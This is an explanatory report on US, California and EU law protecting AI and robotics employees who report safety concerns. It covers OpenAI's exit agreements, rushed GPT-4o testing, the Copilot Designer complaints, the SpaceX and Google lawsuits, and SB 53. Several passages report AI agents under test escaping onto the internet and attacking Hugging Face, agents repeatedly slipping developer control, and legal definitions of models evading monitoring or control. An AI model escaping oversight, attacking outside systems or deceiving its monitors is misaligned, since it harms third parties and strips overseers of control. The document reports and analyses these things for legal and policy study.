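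The new protection also starts later than it should. Section 806, as published by OSHA, covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports, and a company preparing its first public share sale usually meets neither condition until the SEC declares its registration effective. If an engineer warned before then that the draft prospectus exaggerated the company's safety testing, and her employer fired her before the listing, section 806 would probably not protect her, even though investors were about to rely on that document.

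Once a company is listed, an employee's protection depends in large part on what the company has told the public. Suppose a listed AI company states that, before release, it tests whether each model can help someone make biological weapons. An engineer who tells her manager that the latest model was released untested, and that investors were told otherwise, has a good claim to protection. If she writes only that the tests are too easy, she has probably just given an engineering opinion. Baig's case suggests that her report should identify the statement to investors. The company may still argue that the misstatement was not material. That argument would be stronger if the skipped test concerned a minor product, and weaker if the company promotes its safety to investors.

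Section 806 does not protect employees of private companies such as Figure unless their employer is a contractor for a public company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which is unrelated to *Lawson v. PPG*, the California paint case, the Supreme Court extended the section to employees of private firms that advise public mutual funds. Later courts have disagreed about how much further it reaches, so employees of a robot maker that supplies a listed carmaker cannot be sure they are covered.

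The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers employees of private companies. It forbids employers to retaliate against people who report securities violations, allows double back pay, and lets employees sue without going to OSHA first. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Secrecy agreements that discourage such reports can therefore leave employees without its protection. Several appeals courts have also allowed employers to send Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration. An engineer at a private robot company who tells only her manager that the company is deceiving investors has neither federal protection and must rely on state law.

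## OpenAI and Microsoft: complaints to regulators and the public

In 2024, employees who thought OpenAI and Microsoft were neglecting safety took their complaints to regulators, legislators and journalists rather than to court. Most who gave their names had resigned or still had their jobs, so they had no dismissal to sue over. They would also have struggled to name a law that the companies' testing had broken.

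### The exit agreements and the open letter

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

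The exit documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity, and at least two former employees had only seven days to accept the terms. When one of them hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI was private, so its staff could normally sell shares only when it arranged a sale, and excluding him could have made his stake almost useless for years.

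Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized the next day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But he had signed the 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company this power, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, said in an April 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. The filing supported Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, which did not depend on who had known about the exit agreements.

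Six days after the Vox report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with "mutual" clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such a clause, and they may also know the most. On share sales, OpenAI said only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

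Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4. Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Devin Kim's suit against xAI later faced the same problem.

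The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This goes well beyond section 1102.5, which covers reports to the government or inside the company but not to a newspaper. A company could reasonably object that each employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. OpenAI told FOX Business that it agreed with the letter's call for government oversight (*OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*), but the four requests were addressed to companies, not the government.

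### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

That same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI with the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, described it in a July 1 letter to the SEC chairman. The Washington Post made the letter public in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

The letter concerns OpenAI's contracts, not its test results. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI allegedly banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, kept the agreements secret, and made staff give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that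 the company's whistleblower policy protects employees' rights and that OpenAI had already removed the ban on criticism. Her statement to the Post did not address the consent requirement or the waiver of awards, although both could violate SEC rules.

Rule 21F-17 has been in force since 2011, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023). It forbids any action that would hinder someone from reporting a suspected securities violation to SEC staff, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

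Rule 21F-17(a) can apply to private companies because it begins "No person may", whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower section lists particular kinds of company. Private companies can also break securities law. According to Calitri's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, the SEC first used the rule against a private company in September 2023. Calitri's law firm represents the OpenAI whistleblowers.

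That company was Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy business. The law firm Willkie reports that the SEC examined 22 separation agreements Monolith had signed over three years. They allowed former employees to talk to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. Holland & Knight's *SEC Settlements Over Whistleblower Protections Pile Up* (2023) reports that Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting the findings, even though the SEC had not found that it stopped anyone from reporting. The OpenAI whistleblowers allege a similar waiver of awards. The alleged consent requirement looks more serious, because employees would have to tell the company before telling the government.

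A company can violate Rule 21F-17 before anyone has reported anything, and the SEC doesn't need to show that anyone was punished for reporting. But employees generally can't sue under the rule, and the penalty doesn't go to the people who signed the agreements. The rule also doesn't protect anyone's job, so someone fired for reporting has to rely on an anti-retaliation law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

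The rule also covers only communication with the SEC. A contract may still forbid an engineer from sharing her company's confidential test results with a journalist. But a contract that forbids her from sharing them with *anyone* could violate the rule, because "anyone" includes the SEC.

Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On August 1, 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how often staff had asked permission to talk to federal authorities (Grassley (2024)). As of December 5, 2026, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC rarely announces that it has closed an investigation, so the lack of an announcement does not mean the company has been cleared.

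### One week to test GPT-4o

The day before it reported on the SEC complaint, the Post described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, such as the risk that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers completed the tests in one week to meet the launch date.

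A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for these tests, agreed that they had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week had been enough. He said the team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the team had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

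A week may be enough to run tests the team has already prepared, but it is more likely to be too short to understand a strange result, and OpenAI had warned its internal safety advisers that they would have little time to analyze the findings. The fallback plan would have helped only if the tests caught the problem. But the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and in August OpenAI published a safety report that rated the model's risk as medium, low enough for release under its own rules. The evidence that OpenAI rushed its process is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it released a dangerous model.

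Grassley overstated the evidence in his letter. He wrote that employees had admitted that OpenAI "skirted" its safety protocols, but in the article, the preparedness team member used that word to deny that it had.

If OpenAI had fired one of the three for objecting, that person would have had a difficult case under section 1102.5, because the testing protocol was OpenAI's own and its promise to the White House to test new models was voluntary. The employee would have needed to argue that OpenAI was misleading customers or investors about the tests.

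OpenAI may not have kept its promise to allow more time for testing. In April 2025, TechBriefly (2025) relayed claims by unnamed sources that testers had less than a week to test o3, a more capable model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

While doing his own tests in December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. On December 14 he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted the letter deleted at once and would send their reasons soon. Jones deleted it but never received the reasons,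 according to his later letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024).

He kept testing and found that Copilot Designer also produced harmful images without any trick. When he typed only "car accident", it sometimes added a sexualized woman, in one case kneeling in front of the car in her underwear. A prompt about teenagers playing assassins produced realistic pictures of children with assault rifles. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product. When it refused, he asked the company to add warnings and change the app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

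On March 6, 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. He told the FTC that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for children while knowing it was not. This was a better legal argument than saying the images were offensive, because offensive images are usually legal. Microsoft could answer that OpenAI had disclosed DALL·E 3's tendency to sexualize women in an October 2023 report on the model, but few parents would have read that report.

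Jones sent the board more than 200 worrying images but did not count how many he had generated to find them, so the rate could be terrible (200 in a thousand) or one that might be hard to avoid (200 in a million). The "car accident" example is stronger evidence because anyone could repeat it.

His letter to the board also criticized how Microsoft handled such reports. Staff could write to an email address that reached five people, but they got no tracking number and no deadline for a reply. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told Jones that the office behind the address did not forward reports about the product to the leader's team. If so, the people who could have fixed the image generator might never have seen the complaints.

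Microsoft told the Associated Press that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Within two days of his letters, it had blocked several of the prompts he had criticized, including "pro choice" and the one about teenage assassins, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024). The tool still produced violent car crash scenes. Blocking a phrase leaves the model unchanged, so different words may produce the same picture. Jones had told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems, which suggests that Microsoft could have done more.

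The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. As of December 5, 2026, it does not appear to have announced any action in response.

### New complaints at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The New York Times did not name the employees, but its reporters saw the messages.

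OpenAI has since said that its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The result is encouraging, though the monitors' designers knew what kind of attack to look for. It also supports the two employees, because it suggests better monitoring could have caught the agents in time.

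David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn. He wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models improve. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson objected to OpenAI's whole approach to testing but did not accuse it of cutting a particular test.

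OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI says the three violated its policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns were not the reason for the firings. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both sides may find it hard to prove their accounts because the messages disappeared.

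These dismissals are only indirectly connected to cuts in testing. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas raised the firings and the ignored warnings in the same letter to Altman. They asked him to explain by November 13, among other things, what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reported on the letter before that deadline and mentioned no lawsuit by the researchers.

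If the researchers sued, section 1102.5 would probably not protect the chats themselves, because Redwood Research is neither their employer nor a government agency. The 2024 open letter had asked companies to let staff take concerns to an independent expert organization, and the researchers say they did roughly that.

### Compared with a lawsuit

Publicity produced the fastest results. OpenAI changed its exit terms within six days of the Vox report, and Microsoft blocked prompts within two days of Jones's letters, after he had complained internally for three months. By December 2026, Figure's former safety chief had been in court for more than a year without a reported ruling. But OpenAI and Microsoft gave up little by making these changes, and Microsoft did not withdraw Copilot Designer. The regulators have taken no visible action in more than two years.

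Speaking publicly is also legally riskier than reporting to the government. Under California law, Jones's letter to the FTC would probably count as a protected report if he reasonably believed the marketing was deceptive, but his LinkedIn post probably would not. Federal trade secret law protects people who confidentially disclose secrets to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not people who disclose them to a reporter. Whistleblowers can report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, while someone who sues over a dismissal normally has to use their own name.

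An SEC whistleblower can earn far more than a dismissed employee, but most will earn nothing. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and only if the penalties exceed $1 million, so a whistleblower in a case the size of Monolith's would get no award. Mondaq reported that the SEC had paid more than $1 billion since 2012, including almost $279 million to one whistleblower. The FTC has no comparable program, and people who write to a newspaper receive no award. A successful retaliation suit can at least replace lost wages. The former OpenAI employees who went to Vox may have done better than most plaintiffs, because the company backed down and some of them kept equity worth millions.

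Test evidence is least likely to become public through a complaint to the SEC. Kohn's firm keeps even the details of its complaint confidential. Jones published his findings, and anyone with Copilot Designer could check them, but few employees have evidence this easy to reproduce. The people who described the GPT-4o tests gave the Post their opinion of the process but no published results.

A government can sue a company over its testing even if no employee does. In 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than published material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the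 case survives any motion to dismiss, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest.

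## How courts have treated disputed test results

No court appears to have ruled on a robot's impact-test data in a retaliation case, so no ruling directly shows how a judge or jury would treat the F.02 measurements. The nearest cases concern rocket parts and computer chips. In the rocket-parts case, a Los Angeles jury ruled for the company after a technician testified that colleagues had falsified tests. In the chip case, a San Jose judge had to decide whether a fired researcher's attack on his employer's published results was only a scientific disagreement.

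### A rocket technician's trial

Jason Blasdell tested electronics for rockets and spacecraft at SpaceX from 2010. He alleged that managers pressured technicians to depart from written test procedures and sign off on tests that nobody had performed. Unlike most test engineers, he could cite a criminal statute that closely fit his complaint. JD Supra reports that he relied on 18 U.S.C. 38, a federal law against fraud involving aircraft or spacecraft parts.

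According to his court papers, as reported by MyNewsLA, Elon Musk went to Blasdell's desk to watch a demonstration of the problems, and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised in October 2013 to hire an outside consultant. When Blasdell asked her in early 2014 whether she had hired one, she allegedly replied only by criticizing how he communicated with management. SpaceX fired him that April for being "disruptive". Two years later he sued under section 1102.5 and for wrongful discharge and defamation.

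*SpaceX whistleblower termination case heads to trial* (Cuniff, 2017) reported that Judge William Fahey dismissed the defamation claim in early May 2017 but denied summary judgment on the other two claims. SpaceX's lawyer, Lynne Hermle, had argued that Blasdell never reported a violation of any law. His lawyer answered that Blasdell didn't have to use legal "buzz words". Fahey said the trial would concern whether Blasdell reasonably believed that SpaceX was falsifying test documents, and whether it had fired him for false reasons.

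The judge also ruled that the jury would not evaluate the engineers' scientific decisions or the managers' business judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former SpaceX employee says he was fired for raising concerns about falsified* (2017). Such a limit protects a company from jurors who think it should have tested more. It can also help the employee, who doesn't have to prove how much testing a rocket part needs.

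Evidence of falsified records is harder to limit to one purpose, because it supports the employee's belief but can also lead jurors to judge the testing. *Ex-SpaceX technician's cross-examination testimony alleges falsified reports* (Lehman-Ewing, 2017) describes Blasdell telling the jury how SpaceX had allegedly recorded test results inaccurately to stay on schedule for a NASA contract. Fahey seemed incredulous that SpaceX's own lawyers had opened "a barn door" to this testimony. When one side raises a subject, the judge may let the other side respond with evidence that would otherwise be excluded.

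Before closing arguments, SpaceX asked Fahey to end the case for lack of evidence. Hermle said Blasdell's own testimony showed that the company had no intent to defraud anyone, according to Patel in *SpaceX Fails in Last-Ditch Effort To Have Lawsuit Tossed Out*. Fahey disagreed, saying that customers may have had access to the test data, but he had prosecuted dozens of cases in which data was available and "it was still falsified". He also pointed out that Blasdell had testified to seeing four other technicians falsify data. He concluded that there was "just enough" evidence for the jury to decide.

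On June 7, 2017, the jury rejected Blasdell's $6 million claim by nine votes to three. Nine is the minimum for a verdict in a California civil trial. The jury deliberated for less than 90 minutes according to Orrick's *Los Angeles Jury Hands Sweeping Verdict To SpaceX* (2017), an announcement by the law firm that defended the company, and for about three hours according to NBC Los Angeles' *Jury Clears SpaceX of Wrongdoing in Firing of Employee*.

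Much of SpaceX's defense concerned Blasdell himself. Hermle told the jury that he had started well but became disruptive and unproductive, and had taken it upon himself to monitor his colleagues. She also cited a psychological test by one of Blasdell's own experts, which suggested that he might misread events around him. An employee who seeks compensation for distress risks giving the other side this kind of evidence. Several current and former employees also testified that they had not seen anyone falsify test records.

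According to Mondaq, Hermle told reporters that the verdict had cleared SpaceX "of the allegations that were clearly false". That goes further than the jury findings reported by the Los Angeles Times and JD Supra. The jury found that neither Blasdell's reports nor his alleged refusal to falsify results was a substantial motivating reason for his dismissal. Jurors could have found this even if they believed that technicians had falsified records, or without deciding whether they had.

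The case is also an uncertain guide because the trial took place five years before *Lawson* settled the test for section 1102.5 claims. Blasdell might do better under the contributing-factor test, but the nine jurors may have thought his reports played no part.

### A dispute over chip design

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, objected to how the company had presented its results for an AI method that decides where to put the large components of a computer chip. In an April 2020 paper, Google researchers wrote that in under six hours the method could produce layouts "superhuman or comparable" to those of human experts. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Nature* in June 2021. Part of Chatterjee's job was to evaluate whether Google could sell the method.

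Chatterjee's amended complaint, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Bohm, Ciarimboli and Ortiz, 2023), describes his team's findings. In October 2020 he reported that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the improvements, seemed to outperform Google's method reliably. In another comparison, on 20 chip sections, the AI method ranked first on 13. Chatterjee objected that the 13 wins came from eight variants of the method, and that its developers had customized it for each design while leaving the commercial tools on their default settings. About a third of one competitor's runs had also failed, and the developers had counted them as losses without finding out why.

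In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defend the method they helped invent. They say that in what seems to be the same comparison, engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them. The AI method beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Both accounts could be accurate, because a blind ranking removes bias from the judging but doesn't correct for a badly installed competing tool.

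To turn this dispute into a whistleblower claim, Chatterjee had to explain what law the results could have led Google to break. He offered three theories:

- Google was negotiating a $120 million cloud-computing deal with a chip-design software firm, which the complaint calls Company S. Exaggerated results could have tricked the firm into signing.
- The same exaggeration could have inflated the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company.
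- Google had promised shareholders "high standards of scientific excellence" in its published AI principles, and the paper broke that promise.

The first theory is the most persuasive because it identifies a victim, a misleading message and the money at stake. The second is weaker because one research paper may barely matter to Alphabet's investors. The third treats a general aspiration as a factual promise, which courts seldom accept as a basis for fraud.

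Even the Company S evidence is ambiguous. In one email, Goldie suggested telling the firm that the method had "compared favorably" with its tool. She added that the firm would "naturally assume" the comparison was not *that* favorable if Google said it did not want to turn the method into a product. Chatterjee's lawyers present the email as evidence of deliberate withholding. Google could answer that Company S would have drawn roughly the right conclusion from the message.

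The evidence on causation is unusually direct. In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning that lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year. According to the complaint, the warning cited his "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". Most employers deny that a safety or fraud report led to the punishment, but Google maintained that the report was baseless and unprofessional, so the case depends heavily on whether Chatterjee had reasonable grounds for it.

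Eli Collins, the executive who delivered the warning, had earlier written that he saw "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner, but added in the same message that he saw no cheating, only researchers excited about early results. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee denies having said that.

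In March 2022 a Google committee refused to let Chatterjee's team publish its own paper. He said he would take the matter to Alphabet's chief executive and board, and Google fired him. The complaint dates the firing to May 23, which must be a mistake because he sued on May 6. Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* reports that Google said only that it had "terminated with cause".

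Google asked the court to dismiss the remaining claims, which were brought under section 1102.5 and for wrongful discharge. It called the dispute "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported that Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected the request on July 19, 2023. He wrote that Google's argument assumed that internal personnel matters and reports of unlawful conduct "are always mutually exclusive".

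Chung did not decide whether the chip results were misleading. Google could still contest the tentative ruling at a hearing the next day. As of December 5, 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported how the case ended.

Scientists have continued to disagree about the method. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that human experts typically beat their reconstruction of it, though the researchers could not replicate Google's preliminary training, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Goldie and colleagues respond that leaving out this training removed the method's main advantage, and that *Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it in 2024. An outside expert quoted by Communications of the ACM found the San Diego results consistent with Chatterjee's. This agreement makes his technical doubts look more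 reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone at Google meant to deceive a customer.

### Violation or disagreement?

The California Court of Appeal had already considered Google's distinction in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a college dean's suit under section 1102.5. The trial judge had told the jury that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" are not protected. Proskauer's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Cmty. Coll. Dist.* (2012) reports that the Court of Appeal found this instruction, whose wording came from federal cases about government mismanagement, to be wrong. The law does not protect a complaint that a policy is merely unwise, but it does protect an employee who reports a policy she reasonably believes is illegal, even if she also calls it unwise.

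An engineer can write that a shortened test is bad engineering without negating her claim that it also breaks the law.

The Court of Appeal approved an instruction that "efforts to determine if a practice violates the law" are not protected. This could hurt an engineer who asks the legal department whether a test is required before accusing anyone of skipping it. She might still have a claim if the company fired her because it expected her to report a violation, since section 1102.5 also covers reports that an employer thinks an employee may make.

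An employee who is wrong about the law can still have a claim if her mistake is understandable. In the 2025 pay-disparity case that CalChamber described, the employee had relied on ambiguous guidance from the Labor Commissioner. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court distinguished a reasonable misreading of a real statute from a belief in a law that doesn't exist. A robot engineer who misreads a workplace safety regulation as requiring an impact test would have a better claim than one who assumes some law must require it.

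An employee's report does not have to prove every part of an offense. In *Kirkpatrick v. City of Oakland*, a federal judge rejected the city's argument that a report must contain all the elements of the law the employee thinks someone has broken. But the employee does need some facts. The same ruling discusses *Ferrick v. Santa Clara University*, in which a court found that an employee's allegations gave no reasonable basis for suspecting commercial bribery.

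These decisions suggest how courts would treat common complaints about testing:

| What the employee reports | Law it could involve | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test and recorded a pass | Fraud on the customer; 18 U.S.C. 38 for aircraft or spacecraft parts | Violation |
| The company skipped a test that a regulation requires | The regulation | Violation |
| The company shortened a test after promising buyers the full version | Consumer-protection law or fraud | Violation, if the promise mattered to buyers |
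| The company shortened a test, and no rule or promise set its length | The general duty to keep a workplace safe | Disagreement, unless staff were in danger |
| The company ran the full test but described the results too favorably | Fraud, if it knew and told others | Depends on evidence of what it knew |

Blasdell's allegations belong in the first row and Chatterjee's in the last. Many complaints about rushed tests fall in the fourth row, where workplace safety law helps robot engineers more than chatbot engineers.

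In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed part of a hospital employee's suit against Santa Clara County but let some of his retaliation claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *California County to Face Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2026). The employee said the county fired him for reporting that staff did not follow professional standards for sterilizing equipment. In the similar suit against Wisk, the former manager says the company departed from a software standard.

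### How test data reaches the court

During discovery in federal court, each side can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to what is at stake. Each side can also ask to inspect and test physical objects. Gruendel could therefore request the original sensor readings and ask to repeat his impact test on an F.02.

Figure could object that the case concerns what the plaintiff believed in August 2025, which a new test can't change. A judge might agree and limit him to the data he had at the time. But an employer that calls an employee's warnings baseless makes the technical evidence more relevant, much as SpaceX's lawyers did when they let in testimony about falsified records.

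Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. This duty matters for robots and AI models because their logs can be huge, and systems often delete old ones automatically. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable to the company.

Companies rarely have to publish the documents they hand over in a lawsuit. The judge normally issues a protective order that restricts who may see confidential documents, sometimes to the lawyers and their experts alone. Documents become harder to keep secret when a party files them with the court. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), a case about an alleged vehicle defect, the Ninth Circuit held that a company needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents filed with a motion that is more than tangentially related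 to the merits. A company can meet that standard if the documents contain trade secrets, but not if they would merely embarrass it.

California's state courts, where the Wisk and xAI cases are pending, have a similar rule. The judge must find an interest that outweighs the public's right of access, may not seal more than necessary, and may not seal records just because both sides agree. A judge could black out the design of a robot's motor and leave the measured force visible. If the parties settle before anyone files the data, the public may never see it.

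### The risk of copying files

An employee who expects to be fired may want to copy the test results first. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers some help. It bars state and federal trade-secret claims over confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers, but only if the employee's sole purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who sues for retaliation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if she files any document containing it under seal.

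Under the act, the immunity covers disclosing a secret but does not excuse unlawful access to the material. An engineer who already has the impact-test file is safer than one who uses a colleague's password to get it. The company may also sue for breach of contract or under a computer-crime law, and courts might not extend the immunity to those claims. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's trade-secret suit against an employee who had given its documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet proved that he met the conditions for immunity.

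Tesla sued Martin Tripp, a former employee, accusing him of hacking into its computers and leaking confidential data to a reporter. Reuters' *Judge narrows Tesla lawsuit against former employee, dismisses defamation counterclaim* reports that Judge Miranda Du found no proof that he had caused a $167 million fall in the company's market value. She let other claims by Tesla proceed, including one under Nevada's computer-crime law, and dismissed Tripp's defamation counterclaim. Tripp later agreed to pay Tesla $400,000.

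Courts sometimes excuse an employee for copying company documents if she took only what she needed. In *Erhart v. BofI*, an internal auditor copied documents from a San Diego bank, which sued him. A federal judge allowed him to argue that whistleblower protections justified the copying, but he had to show that it was reasonable. An engineer can reduce the risk by writing down the test date and file name instead of copying the file, so that her lawyer can ask for it in discovery.

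### Who may explain the results

Jurors can't tell from a force curve whether a blow would fracture a skull, so both sides may call expert witnesses. Under federal rules, the judge first decides whether it is more likely than not that an expert's opinion is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. California state judges follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires them to exclude speculative opinions. In both systems, the judge screens the experts' reasoning and the jury chooses between competent experts.

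An expert who applied the simple collision model for robots to a violent blow to the head could have trouble with a court's screening of expert testimony, because the model treats the body as a spring and bone behaves differently at such forces. The expert would do better to rely on measurements from the robot and published fracture tests, and to give a range of estimates.

Gruendel would not need an expert to tell the jury what he measured and why it frightened him, because he would be describing what he believed when he sent his warnings. The judge could instruct jurors to use his calculation only as evidence of that belief. He would probably need an expert to persuade them that the calculation was correct. His retaliation claim doesn't require him to prove that, but jurors may more readily accept that he had good reason to worry if another engineer gets a similar result from the same data.

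## Laws written for AI whistleblowers

When xAI fired Devin Kim in September 2025, no law clearly required the chatbot tests he wanted. Later that month California passed a law, effective January 1, 2026, that would have helped him with part of what he reported. In August 2026 the European Union extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. Congress has considered several bills to protect AI employees but does not appear to have passed one as of December 5, 2026.

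### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a single model, including later fine-tuning. Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

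The whistleblower sections protect only a "covered employee", an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

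- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

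This definition excludes much of what AI employees have complained about. Kim worked on xAI's safety team, so he would probably have been a covered employee. His warning about biological weapons could have qualified, but SB 53 does not list ordinary bombs and would not have protected his August report on racial bias. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Few cases of harm to children would involve a single incident with 50 victims, so the definition would probably exclude most concerns of this kind.

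SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects those who report a violation of the duties it places on developers.

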